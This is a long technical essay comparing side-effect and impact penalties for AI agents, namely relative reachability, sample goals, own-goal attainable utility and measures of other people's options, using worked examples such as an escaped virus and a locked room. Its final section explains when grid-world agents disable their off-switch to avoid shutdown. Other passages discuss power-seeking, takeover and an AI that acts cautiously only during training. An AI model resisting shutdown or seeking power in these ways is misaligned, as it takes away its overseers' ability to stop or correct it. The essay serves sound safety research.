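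Filan describes a related case in which a robot has already broken one of two vases and should still walk around the other. With the starting-state or inaction baseline, unreachability is already 1 after the first break and cannot rise, so the robot has no reason to spare the second vase. With the stepwise baseline, the comparison starts from the room with one vase left, so breaking it adds a penalty of 1. The stepwise baseline can therefore protect the second vase, but it cannot help when a single action might break either one vase or a hundred.

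### Ten things to break

Relative reachability and the sample-goals penalty both respond to the size of a change, but they measure size differently. Suppose a room contains ten independent items that the agent can break but nobody can mend. The room then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, and at the start the agent can reach all of them.

Each break halves the number of reachable states, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for the first break and 0.25 for the second. With one sample goal per item, each break makes one goal in ten unattainable, so the average loss is 0.1 per break.

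Random goals, with a reward between 0 and 1 for each arrangement, give a much smaller number. As in the four-state room, an agent with a discount factor close to 1 can get roughly the best reward within reach. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in nearly this way, as its average ability to achieve a range of goals. For uniformly random rewards, they get a power of 1/2 in a state the agent can never leave and 2/3 in a state where it can either stay or move somewhere else for good. In general, the best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the first break in the room lowers the average best reward from 1024/1025 to 512/513, a loss of about 0.001.

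The table gives the unscaled penalty for successive breaks with the stepwise baseline. The own-goal penalty is 0 for every break if the agent's task does not need the items.

| Penalty | First break | Second break | Tenth break | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, no discounting | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Sample goals, one per item | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sample goals, random over arrangements | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
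| Own goal, items not needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither the baseline nor the counting rule explains the differences in the first column. All three baselines are the same state at the first step, and breaking an item makes nothing easier to reach, so there are no gains to count. Tong and colleagues meant to penalize only negative effects, but they identify these by a fall in the agent's ability to achieve imagined goals, and breaking something worthless also lowers that ability.

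Suppose that nine of the items are bread wrappers and the tenth is a family heirloom. All four calculations treat the items as interchangeable, so a penalty can depend on how many items are already broken but not on which one breaks next. If an agent's task requires it to tear all nine wrappers, relative reachability adds only 0.001 for breaking the heirloom as well, in any order, because the harmless changes alone bring the penalty close to its maximum. Random goals have the opposite pattern, because the loss from each break grows as options run out. Breaking the heirloom adds 0.001 if it is the only thing the agent breaks and 0.17 if the agent also tears every wrapper.

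Suppose the agent loses 1.39 in reward by sparing the heirloom, as it did by sparing the vase. If the heirloom is the only item at risk, then for the agent to spare it, the penalty weight must exceed 2.8 with relative reachability, 14 with one goal per item and about 1,400 with random goals. If the agent has to tear the nine wrappers anyway, the figures are about 1,400, 14 and 8, in the same order. No weight is enough with the own-goal penalty. A weight of 1,400 is hardly usable, because a penalty of 0.1 for a necessary step would reduce the agent's reward by 140.

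With one goal per item, the scaling that Turner and colleagues use raises the penalty from 0.1 for the first break to 1 for the tenth, because only one goal is left to lose before the tenth break.

### Why five random goals were enough

The number of random goals determines whether a change affects the penalty at all, and the number of states determines how large the penalty is. This explains why a loss of 0.001 is consistent with the grid-world experiments, in which five random goals were enough to prevent side effects.

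When a break makes half of the arrangements unreachable, each random goal has an even chance of losing its best arrangement. The chance that none of five goals loses its best arrangement is therefore 1 in 32, whether the room has four arrangements or a million. This fits Turner's informal explanation that abilities tend to rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues argue that if they didn't, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

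The loss shrinks as the number of states grows. If an action halves n reachable states, average ability falls by a fraction of 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.17 for 4 states, 0.03 for 32 and 0.001 for 1,024. In the crate world, where the goal was worth 1, taking a safe route that is two steps longer lowers the agent's reward by about 0.008. With the weight of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used, a penalty of about 0.012 is enough to make the safe route worthwhile. An action that halves the reachable states gives at least that penalty in any world with up to about 80 states, and the grid worlds had dozens. Pushing the crate into the corner does not halve the states exactly, but the estimate shows why a small penalty was enough there and would not be in a larger room.

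In a larger room, the penalty for ordinary movement can also exceed the penalty for damage. Turner, Smith and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, its power in the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.996, the limit is 0.004. A harmless step across the room could therefore change the agent's average ability more than breaking the first of the ten items would.

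Turner expected this kind of problem in *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an online essay on the experiments. He noted that the crate world had significantly more states than the others, and that results there suffered most when the agent had few goals. He thought serious environments might need exponentially more goals. In SafeLife, any of millions of states could be the best one for a random goal, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn how to achieve that goal.

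Turner and colleagues therefore stopped using independent random rewards for SafeLife. They trained an encoder, a neural network that compresses what the agent sees, on images from random exploration. The encoder reduced each image to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary goal. The agent did worse on most tasks when they replaced the encoder with a random projection, which mixes the parts of the image without any training. Adding goals lowered the agent's reward from 30.9 with one goal to 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. This surprised the researchers, who could not explain it.

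The ten items suggest why a structured goal gives a larger loss when something breaks. Suppose a goal gives each intact item a random value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values. On average, an untouched room is worth 5 and breaking one item lowers that by 0.5, or a tenth. This loss is a hundred times larger than with random goals over arrangements. Both kinds of goal are random, but the structured one describes the room as ten items instead of 1,024 unrelated arrangements. Any single goal of this kind will still undervalue some items by chance, and the heirloom may be one of them.

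### Air molecules and hurricanes

Filan's two data-centre cases show how much depends on the description. In both, an AI has to cool a data centre on a planet with chaotic weather, where almost any action eventually moves nearly every air molecule. In the first case, the AI can do nothing, cool the data centre normally or cause a new ice age. People want normal cooling, but the ice age cools the data centre more efficiently and disturbs the molecules just as much.

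Suppose that normal cooling is worth 10 and the ice age 11, and that a measure over molecules gives both the maximum penalty of 1. The AI chooses the ice age at weights below 11 and does nothing at higher weights, so no weight makes it cool the building normally. Unreachability fails in the same way in the box world. *Low impact* describes the general problem as a penalty that every action has already "maxed out", so it no longer affects which action the AI chooses.

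Random goals defined over molecules would probably fail in the opposite direction. So many arrangements are reachable in any future that the highest achievable reward for a random goal would always be close to 1, and the penalty would be close to 0 for everything. Relative reachability and the sample-goals penalty would then give very different numbers, but neither could distinguish the ice age from normal cooling.

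Filan suggests describing the air by its average motion in each region. An ice age then shows up as a large change, while a different arrangement of molecules does not. The second case shows that a description can also be too coarse. In it, any action moves hurricanes around while their total number stays about the same. Normal cooling sends some to empty land. The AI could instead direct them at industrial countries, which would then emit less greenhouse gas, making the data centre easier to cool. A description that includes only the number of hurricanes shows no difference between these outcomes. It would also have to include where they strike, and the measure would still need some reason to treat a ruined city as worse than a flattened desert.

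Lindner and colleagues add two problems. First, a coarser description does not make the world less chaotic, so an agent's ordinary movements may still change something visible, such as tomorrow's weather. Designers can accept a heavy penalty on an unusual action like firing a weapon, but a heavy penalty on moving about stops the agent from working. Second, an advanced system may improve its own description of the world, and the designers would then lose control of how detailed it is. The Arbital article describes a dangerous version of this, in which an AI with a simple model of the world might behave cautiously during training, then learn that all its actions affect every particle. The penalty would then stop influencing its choices, and by that time the AI might be too capable to shut down.

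Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, which penalizes an AI for shifting the probabilities of many coarse variables, is meant to ignore some chaotic effects. In their example, the AI makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter, and eating apricots instead of biscuits leads the voter to swing a very close election. They argue that this should count as low impact because many other small events could have had the same effect. Filan is less sure, since an AI that could influence many close calls might gain a lot of control over important events. The Arbital article raises the concern that counting only foreseeable effects could excuse an AI that releases poison without knowing whom it will hurt.

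The own-goal penalty avoids the problem of describing the air because it compares only how well the agent can do its own task. If an ice age is the most effective way to cool the data centre, starting one brings close to the full penalty, and normal cooling brings a smaller one. This difference depends on the ice age being useful to the agent.

### Adding importance

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight in the relative reachability sum, which the agent could learn from human feedback. These weights can distinguish the heirloom from the wrappers. Without discounting, the penalty for an action is the total weight of the states it makes unreachable, so tearing a wrapper has a small penalty only if the states with that wrapper whole have little weight. This is strange, because nobody objects to whole wrappers.

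Suppose the states in which a given wrapper is intact have 1% of the total weight, those in which the heirloom is intact have 90%, and the weights for the ten items are independent. The penalty is then 0.01 for tearing the first wrapper and 0.9 for breaking the heirloom, or 0.82 if the agent has already torn all nine wrappers. The heirloom stays protected, and the designers need ten numbers instead of 1,024. Setting the weight for intact wrappers to zero has the same result as leaving the wrappers out of the description.

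Weights help only if they reflect importance. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) presents a method for teaching an agent skills that each change one part of its surroundings and leave the rest alone. It weights each variable by a constant divided by the variable's range, so that variables with large values do not dominate the penalty. But a wrapper and an heirloom that can each be either whole or broken have the same range, so they get the same weight.

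An agent can also infer people's preferences from the state of the room. Krakovna and colleagues cite a method by Shah and others that assumes people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room, for example, suggests that people have taken care not to break it. Turner and colleagues note that the method requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of features. Krakovna and colleagues expect it to cause interference because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

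Designers can also choose the auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues imagine training a factory robot to handle vases, then clean, then make widgets, and reusing what it learned as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The robot would then be penalized for breaking vases, making messes or damaging equipment, without anyone listing each kind of damage. The penalty would protect an heirloom if some earlier task depended on it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lets designers replace the estimates of ability with any scoring function. Lindner and colleagues object that designers can get the auxiliary goals wrong just as they can get the task reward wrong.

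They also suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the agent should ask its designer for feedback, which resembles Filan's suggestion that the bread-maker might ask before grinding the wheat. How useful the questions are would still depend on the measure. If the agent asked whenever the relative reachability penalty exceeded 0.05, it would ask about only the first four of the ten items it was going to break. If it started with the wrappers, it would ask about four of them and never about the heirloom.

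## Harm that leaves the agent's power unchanged

An agent can do great harm while its own abilities stay the same. This is a hard case for own-power penalties and relative reachability, because both start from what the agent itself can do. By contrast, an agent that breaks an heirloom loses at least one option, because it can no longer do anything that needs the heirloom whole.

### The escaped virus

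In 2020 Krakovna described such a case to Turner, who had just proposed the own-goal penalty. A laboratory has a general-purpose AI design new viruses, and the AI accidentally lets one escape. The resulting pandemic kills most people and perhaps most life. If the AI earns its reward by designing viruses and the pandemic doesn't help it design more, it incurs the own-goal penalty for reading a biology textbook but not for causing the pandemic.

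Suppose the AI can design one virus per step for a reward of 1, which rises to 2 after it spends a step reading a textbook. With a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable utility is 18 before reading and 20 afterward. Reading raises it by 2, and waiting for a step would lose 1.8, so the scaled penalty for reading is 2/1.8, or about 1.1. The escape doesn't change attainable utility, so its penalty is 0. At a penalty weight above 7.2, the AI stops reading textbooks, but no weight gives it a reason to spend a step sterilizing its equipment instead of designing another virus.

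The penalty counts no gain or loss from the pandemic because the AI can earn the same reward with or without it. Neither the baseline nor the counting rule causes this result. If the pandemic also cut off the laboratory's electricity, the AI would have a reason to prevent it, but that reason would come from the task reward, not the penalty.

The other measures give different results because they include more than the AI's task. Suppose the designers describe the outside world as ten cities, each alive or dead, giving 1,024 possible states, and the pandemic kills all ten. The table gives the unscaled penalty, with no discounting for relative reachability and a discount factor close to 1 for random goals, and ignores the delay before anyone dies.

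| Penalty | AI reads a textbook | Virus kills all ten cities |
|---|---|---|
| Own goal, scaled | 1.1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, AI could infect each city separately | 0 | 0.999 |
| Relative reachability, AI can only infect all or none | 0 | 0.001 |
| Random goals, AI could infect each city separately | 0 | 0.50 |
| Random goals, AI can only infect all or none | 0 | 0.17 |

The same ten cities die in the second and third rows. An AI that can infect cities one at a time can reach all 1,024 states before the escape and one afterward. An AI that can only infect all of them or none can reach two states before and one afterward, a loss of about a thousandth of the total. The relative reachability penalty for killing everyone therefore depends on how precisely the AI could have chosen its victims. Penalties based on random goals are less sensitive to this because they depend on the best reachable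 state, and in both cases there is a fair chance that the escape puts that state out of reach.

The zeros for reading depend on the description leaving out what the AI knows. If the description records whether the AI has read the textbook, and the AI can't forget it, reading also puts half of the states out of reach. The penalty for reading in the second row then rises to 0.5, half the penalty for the pandemic. With random goals, it would be only 0.0005.

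The sample-goals penalty also depends on what the goals are about. For the real world, Turner proposed goals that concern only the agent's own actions and observations. If the AI only ever observes the inside of the laboratory, none of these goals depends on the cities, so the escape has no penalty.

The penalty also depends on when the harm occurs. An AI that could still contain the virus an hour after the escape has not yet lost access to any states, so the stepwise baseline needs an inaction rollout to count the deaths. If each step is an hour and people start dying after a month, a discount factor of 0.996 leaves about 6% of the loss, and one of 0.9 leaves practically nothing. The inaction baseline needs no rollout here because it adds the loss to the penalty once the cities are dead, and again at every later step.

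Finally, the escape is an accident. Suppose skipping the sterilizing step saves 2 in reward and carries a 1% chance of an escape. Even with the largest penalty in the table, the expected loss is only about 0.01, so the weight must exceed 200 for the AI to sterilize its equipment. If the AI can only infect all the cities or none, the weight must exceed 200,000. If the AI's model of the world doesn't predict the escape, no penalty calculated from that model can prevent it.

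### The swapped object

The own-goal penalty reduces the agent's abilities to one number, as do other measures of total power such as empowerment, which Amodei and colleagues considered and criticized. Krakovna and colleagues describe a side effect that a penalty on lost empowerment would miss. An agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, and the vase breaks at the end of the belt. The agent can no longer reach states with an intact vase but can now reach states with an uneaten dish, so its total control over the world may be the same as before.

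In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Suppose the agent could reach states a and b from the baseline and can now reach a and c. Empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, in both cases, so the empowerment penalty is zero. Relative reachability compares the states one by one. State b is no longer reachable, a loss of 1 out of 3 states, so the penalty is 1/3. If the measure also counts gains, state c adds another 1/3.

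A penalty based on random goals can be zero or positive for the same action, depending on whether it combines the goals before or after measuring the change in ability. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the agent's average ability is 2/3 whether it can reach a and b or a and c. A penalty on the change in average ability, which is close to how Turner, Smith and colleagues define power, is therefore zero. The sample-goals penalty instead measures the change for each goal, then adds up the sizes. Replacing b with c lowers the agent's ability for goals that reward b most and raises it for goals that reward c most. The average size of the change is 1/6, or 1/12 if the penalty counts only losses.

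So a penalty on power as a single total can't protect anything the agent replaces with something equally useful to it. This weakness comes from the measure, since the baseline is the same in all three calculations. Turner and colleagues rejected empowerment because of a separate problem, its heavy dependence on how the designers encode the agent's actions.

### The pacing human

One of the five worlds that Turner and colleagues used contains a person who paces back and forth across the agent's shortest route. If the agent bumps into the person, the person disappears.

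The agent without a penalty walked straight into the person. All six agents with a penalty went around, so in this world it made no difference whether the penalty used relative reachability or random goals, or which baseline or counting rule the AUP variants used.

They all passed because the collision is irreversible and the description of the world includes the person. Suppose the person can be on any of three squares or gone. After the collision, the agent can no longer reach any state with the person on a square, so it loses three-quarters of all states. If the collision instead left the person still pacing but with a broken arm, and the description recorded only the person's location, neither measure would count the injury.

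Neither group ran the own-goal penalty in this world, but we can calculate what it would do. Suppose the direct route takes three steps and the detour five, as in the room with the vase. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step toward the goal brings a penalty of about 1.1 times the weight, except the last, after which there is no reward left to earn. The direct route has two penalized steps. The detour has three, because its first step leads away from the goal and the agent has to make up the distance. After discounting, the total penalty would be about 2.1 times the weight for walking into the person and 2.7 times the weight for going around. The own-goal penalty therefore makes the detour less attractive than it would be with no penalty.

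### The locked room

Relative reachability and random goals do well in the pacing human case because the agent can't bring the person back. They do much worse when the agent could undo the harm but doesn't.

Suppose an agent locks a door with a person inside who has no key, and the agent could unlock it in one step. Without discounting, relative reachability gives a penalty of zero, because the agent can still reach every state it could reach before. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss averaged over the two states is 0.05, because the unlocked state is one step further away. The average loss over two sample goals, "door locked" and "door unlocked", is also 0.05 of the maximum. In the four-state room, the agent got almost the same penalty for walking from one side to the other. The own-goal penalty is zero if the agent's task doesn't involve the door.

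The length of the imprisonment matters only with some baselines. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the 0.05 penalty once. The locked door then becomes part of the baseline, so keeping the person inside for a year adds nothing. An inaction rollout barely helps, because the agent could still unlock the door at every later step. The loss grows only when something irreversible happens in the rollout, such as the person starving, and a death 20 steps away counts for about an eighth as much as an immediate one. With the inaction or starting-state baseline, the agent incurs 0.05 at every step until it opens the door, so it has a reason to open it.

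Both measures wrongly treat what the agent could do as if it were available to the person. Turner has drawn this distinction himself. Someone who seizes land could still let the former owner farm it, but that doesn't mean they will. His defence on AXRP, that people lose little if they can still correct the robot, applies to the locked room only if the robot unlocks the door when the person asks.

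### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner accepted that the agent's power and ours are different things. He bases his case for penalizing the agent's power on a conjecture about why AI would cause disasters. Writing under his online name, TurnTrout (2020) argues in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that the best policies for an unaligned goal tend to be catastrophic because such a goal gives the agent a reason to seek power. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want, and an unaligned goal is one whose best policies don't all do what people want.

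The essay derives the conjecture from two claims. One is that people can still achieve a good deal in the long run as long as they keep control of the future. The other is that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control only if this gives it more power to pursue its own goal. If both are true, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe.

The essay allows for exceptions. An agent that values harming people for its own sake would cause a catastrophe without any need for power. An AI that mismanages the electrical grid could trigger a nuclear war. Turner claims that such cases are not the main reason to worry, because nothing pushes an agent toward them.

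In a comment on the essay, Joe Collman questions the step from the conjecture to the penalty. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but oxygen alone wouldn't save them, because they would die there of other causes. Likewise, power-seeking could be the usual cause of catastrophe without being the only one. Collman suggests a stronger wording, that if the best policy for a goal is catastrophic, the reason is power-seeking. The penalty needs this stronger version, and the grid and the laboratory are counterexamples to it unless accidents don't count.

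In his exchange with Krakovna, Turner gave a further reason to focus on power. He thought power-seeking might be the main way a sufficiently intelligent system affects us. Such a system would realize that breaking vases gets it into trouble, so it would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. He added that if designers can't prevent power-seeking, they can't prevent both that and smaller side effects.

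Krakovna replied that power-seeking is important but that she was not convinced by the conjecture. Other global disasters that people worry about, such as pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, don't require anyone to take over the world. She argued that the world is fragile enough for a very capable AI to set one off without seeking power, and gave the laboratory as her example. Turner's argument works for the vase because its owner is still there to switch the robot off. It works poorly for the virus because a pandemic may kill the people whose reaction was supposed to deter the AI, and because a system can't avoid an accident it doesn't foresee.

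Turner conceded part of Krakovna's criticism. She expected the own-goal penalty to do badly in SafeLife, the game in which his group had tested random goals, and he agreed that it was "wildly inappropriate" for problems of that kind. He explained that SafeLife has nobody for the agent to gain power over, and that people can affect the game only through the agent, so it should preserve their options by preserving its own. He called it a great question where the boundary between such problems and others lies, and left it open. Krakovna answered that if she cared only about the green patterns in the game, an agent that permanently destroyed them would be a catastrophe for her, however little power it had.

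The laboratory case fits neither of Turner's two kinds of problem. People can affect the world without the AI, so his argument for preserving its options doesn't apply. The disaster doesn't come from power-seeking, so his argument for limiting its power doesn't apply either.

The other half of the conjecture, that unaligned agents would seek power on a catastrophic scale, is also disputed. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims that people often confuse: that power helps with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and the first doesn't establish it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things.

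Thorstad applies the same test to the theorems of Turner, Smith and colleagues, which show that most goals favor states with more options and hence favor avoiding shutdown. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. The network offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorems imply that most goals favor going there. Either designers can neutralize most agents this easily, or a sophisticated agent would treat the network much like being shut down, in which case counting options is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

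This argument shows that the leading reasons for expecting power-seeking are inadequate, not that power-seeking is unlikely. It still weakens the case for an own-goal penalty, which gives up protection against escaped viruses to concentrate on power-seeking.

### Whose goals the penalty protects

Shah thought research should aim mainly at preventing AI from causing catastrophes on purpose, and he liked the conjecture because it made that idea more precise. But he rejected the own-goal penalty, and his objection would stand even if the conjecture were true.

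Shah began with Turner's own definition, on which an event has an impact on someone if it changes what they can attain. To prevent a catastrophe, a penalty should therefore discourage the AI from changing what people can attain. But the own-goal penalty limits how well the AI can pursue its own goal, which differs from people's goals, since otherwise no penalty would be needed. Shah asked why limiting the AI in this way should keep people able to pursue their goals.

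Shah considered whether limiting an AI's ability to pursue its own goal could protect people by keeping the AI's power low. If the AI has little power, perhaps everyone else can pursue their goals about as well as they could if it didn't exist. He accepted that keeping an AI's power low would probably work, but he didn't believe that the own-goal penalty would do this unless it was so strong that the AI did nothing.

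The laboratory case casts doubt on the link between harm and changes in the agent's power. People's power collapses when the virus escapes, although the AI's power doesn't change. A weak agent is less likely to cause a disaster on this scale, but in a laboratory full of dangerous viruses even a weak agent might cause one by leaving a door open.

### Measuring other people's options

The direct remedy is to calculate what people can attain instead of what the agent can. In the locked room, suppose the person has two possible goals, being inside or being outside, each with a reward of 1 per step. With the door unlocked, they can attain 10 for being inside and 9 for being outside, because leaving takes a step. With the door locked, they can attain 10 and 0. The average loss is 0.45 of the maximum, nine times the 0.05 calculated from the agent's abilities. In the laboratory, everyone the virus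 kills goes from some attainable utility to none, however precisely the AI could have chosen its victims.

*Be Considerate*, by Alamdari and colleagues, gives an agent a reward of this kind. The agent does not need to know who else exists, what they want or what they can do. Its designers assume a probability distribution over value functions, each of which gives the value that some possible person could attain from each state. They add a function of this distribution to the agent's reward, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that sets how much other people's prospects count. In one version of the problem, others can act only after the agent finishes. This suits a robot that tidies a kitchen overnight, but because only the final state matters, a person whom the robot locked in at midnight and let out at dawn would count as unharmed.

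The distribution has to come from somewhere. Tong and colleagues point out that it is hard to get other people's rewards, or estimates of what a state is worth to them, in a real environment, and that inferring them from behavior takes a lot of computation. Their agent uses its own experience instead. It learns how well it could achieve a set of random goals from each position, and then asks how well it could achieve them from the position of the other person. For N random goals, the extra reward for an action a is

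$$R_{emp}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(Q_i(s^{others},a) - Q_i(s^{others},\varnothing)\Big)$$

Here s^{others} is the state as seen from the other person's position. The agent also gets a side-effect penalty that counts only its own losses. The researchers tested the two terms in small worlds that recall the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The environment gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, subtracts 0.01 per step, and gives nothing for saving anyone. An agent that enters a vat stays there until the episode ends, so it can learn what it loses by being trapped.

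The results for two of the worlds show what each term contributes. Each figure is the share of episodes in which the agent freed the person.

| Terms in the agent's reward | Person's vat on the direct route | Person's vat off to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 98.7% | 0% |
| Task and side-effect penalty | 0.3% | 0% |
| Task and other person's prospects | 100% | 99.8% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.8% |

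The agent rewarded only for its task freed the person by accident when it smashed the vat to take a shortcut. With the side-effect penalty, the agent left the vat intact and the person inside. The agent didn't put the person there, so their imprisonment is part of the baseline and the penalty counts only the broken vat. Once the reward included the other person's prospects, the agent went out of its way to free them. That term doesn't replace the penalty, because the agent without the penalty smashed an empty vat in more than 99% of episodes.

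The method works here because the agent and the person are equally helpless inside a vat. It would fail in the locked room. If an agent with a key imagined itself in the person's place, it could still unlock the door and leave, so it would estimate the person's loss at 0.045 of the maximum, a tenth of the real loss. Similarly, an agent that doesn't need air would estimate that a person in an airless room loses nothing.

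Other researchers want agents to increase human power, not just preserve it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, define an objective that combines the long-term power of many people, where power is the ability to pursue a wide variety of possible goals. The agent maximizes this objective "softly", favoring better actions without always choosing the best one. They cautiously suggest that this could be safer than having an agent maximize a direct measure of human welfare. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that the objective must have a particular mathematical form to satisfy certain desirable properties.

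One of these properties is aversion to inequality. Suppose two people can each attain 10, and the agent locks one of them away, which gives the other full use of the house. The first can now attain 0 and the second 20. The total is still 20, so a penalty on lost total power would miss the imprisonment, just as a penalty on lost empowerment missed the broken vase. If the objective instead adds up the square roots of what each person can attain, it falls from 6.3 to 4.5, so the agent has a reason not to lock the first person away.

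The combined measure must be based on what people can actually do, so Heitzig and Potham include people's limited rationality and their social norms. An open door doesn't help someone who doesn't know about it, and social norms would keep most people from breaking a window to leave a meeting. Designers need such a model for everyone the agent might affect. Turner saw avoiding this work as an advantage of own-power penalties, since the agent can calculate its attainable utility from its reward without locating any people in the world.

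Rewarding an agent for the options people have can also lead the agent to interfere again. The diner in the sushi restaurant has two options while the dish is on the belt, to eat it or to leave it, and only one after the meal. An agent that maximizes the diner's options would gain by keeping the dish out of reach of everyone who might eat it, including the diner. The earlier remedy of comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing should work here too, but it turns the objective back into a penalty and gives the agent no reason to rescue anyone from a vat.

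Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, gives a more basic reason for including other people. Balogh proves that if a learner's objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to the recipient of its actions, it learns the same behavior when the harmful and harmless outcomes are swapped. The same reasoning applies to the own-goal penalty, because the agent calculates it from its own reward. If the virus designer's reward and observations don't depend on what happens to the cities, it learns the same behavior whether the virus is deadly or harmless.

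Balogh's own agent has a fixed list of harms, defined by changes in the recipient's condition. In a small simulated world, people ask for water and the agent must bring it within two steps. Clean water scores 1, a missed deadline 0.2 and poisoned water 0. Each action gets the highest score that the agent can still guarantee after taking it, if it acts well from then on. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the agent can carry on with its own task without immediately harming anyone, but it then has too little time to replace the water and deliver it, so this action scores 0.2. The agent may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, or the best available if none does.

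This rule is a veto rather than a penalty, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. That would help in the laboratory, where a weight of 200 was too low to make the AI sterilize its equipment when its only options were to infect all the cities or none. In 486 test episodes, the agent caused no avoidable harm. But Balogh offers no guarantee outside the worlds designers have described in advance, and the agent avoids only the harms on its list.

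## Power gained without damage: the disabled off-switch

An agent that disables its own off-switch may damage nothing anybody values, but it gains power because its operators can no longer stop it. A penalty that detects only damage would be zero here, so the case shows whether a measure also discourages gaining power.

In 2018 Turner built the off-switch world that both groups later used in their experiments. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The episode ends unless the agent disables the off-switch by touching it within its first two steps. An indicator turns yellow one step before shutdown and red at shutdown. The agent can't reach the goal in time, so it either disables the switch and collects the reward or accepts shutdown and gets no reward. The designers want it to accept shutdown. The world has about 19 states and contains no people, so the switch is the only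 sign that anyone might want to stop the agent.

### Why counting only losses fails

A three-state model shows what each penalty detects. The agent is running with a working switch, running with a disabled switch, or at the goal. While the switch works, the agent can reach all three states. After disabling it, the agent can reach only the disabled-switch state and the goal. Shutdown ends the episode, so the agent can then reach none of the states.

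In the inaction baseline, the shutdown has already happened. An agent that has disabled the switch can reach two more states than in the baseline and has lost none. Without discounting, the relative reachability penalty is 0 if it counts only losses and 0.67 if it also counts gains. The sample-goals penalty works the same way, since a shut-down agent can't achieve any goal and disabling the switch raises the agent's ability to achieve nearly all of them.

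Turner, writing as TurnTrout, predicted in 2018 that relative reachability would fail in this world and pass in the six others he had tried. It did fail here, but so did the sample-goals penalty when it counted only losses. The table combines the results of both studies.

| Baseline | Changes counted | Krakovna and colleagues (both measures) | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Losses | Disables the switch | Disables it (relative reachability) |
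| Inaction | Gains and losses | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone (sample goals) |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Losses | Not run | Disables it (sample goals) |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Gains and losses | Not run | Leaves it alone (sample goals) |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | Gains and losses | Not run | Disables it (sample goals) |
| Starting state | Losses | Leaves it alone | Not run |
| Starting state | Gains and losses | Leaves it alone | Disables it (sample goals) |

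With the inaction baseline, changing the counting rule changed the outcome, but replacing relative reachability with the sample-goals penalty did not. Agents with the unreachability penalty, which has no separate rule for gains, left the switch alone under both baselines that Krakovna's group ran.

The two studies' results differ only for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. In the three-state model, an agent that disables the switch can never return to the state where the switch works, a loss of 0.33 at every step under either counting rule. At a high enough weight, this loss outweighs the reward for reaching the goal, but Turner's group may have used too low a weight.

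Even if Krakovna's explanation is right, the starting-state baseline protects the switch only by accident. A shutdown puts all three states out of reach, a loss of 1 compared with the start, but the agent avoids this penalty because penalties stop when the episode ends. If they continued, the agent would lose 1 per step by accepting the shutdown and 0.33 per step by preventing it, so it would disable the switch.

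The result for the inaction baseline also depends on how the designers represent a shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the two counting rules do not differ in an older grid world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. One likely reason is that a stuck agent still occupies a state. If we add that state to the model, an agent that disables its switch can no longer reach it, so even a penalty that counts only losses is 0.25.

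### A shutdown two steps away

Even a penalty that counts gains needs an inaction rollout here. Turner and colleagues show this with one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is running. Their discount factor was 0.996, so an agent that runs forever collects a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.996), or 250.

If the agent disables the switch at the first step, its attainable utility for this goal is 250. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so Turner and colleagues discount the 250 by one step, to 0.996 × 250 = 249. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1. But an agent that kept doing nothing would be off after two steps and could collect no more reward, so the full difference is 250.

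The one-step comparison would work at the second step, because another no-op would end the episode immediately. But the agent avoids the large penalty by acting one step earlier.

After scaling, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1/249, or about 0.004, and the weight of 0.67 reduces it to less than 0.003. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which brings a penalty equal to the full weight of 0.67 and leaves the agent 0.33 of its reward. We estimate that the agent still gains about 0.33 by disabling the switch and finishing the task.

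Turner and colleagues used a rollout that ends at the ninth step. At that point the agent is still running if it disabled the switch, with an attainable utility of 250, and is off if it did nothing, so the unscaled penalty is now 250. If the scaling term stays at 249, disabling the switch lowers the agent's total by about 0.67, from 0.33 to −0.34, so it accepts the shutdown. By the same estimate, it would still disable the switch at weights below about 0.5.

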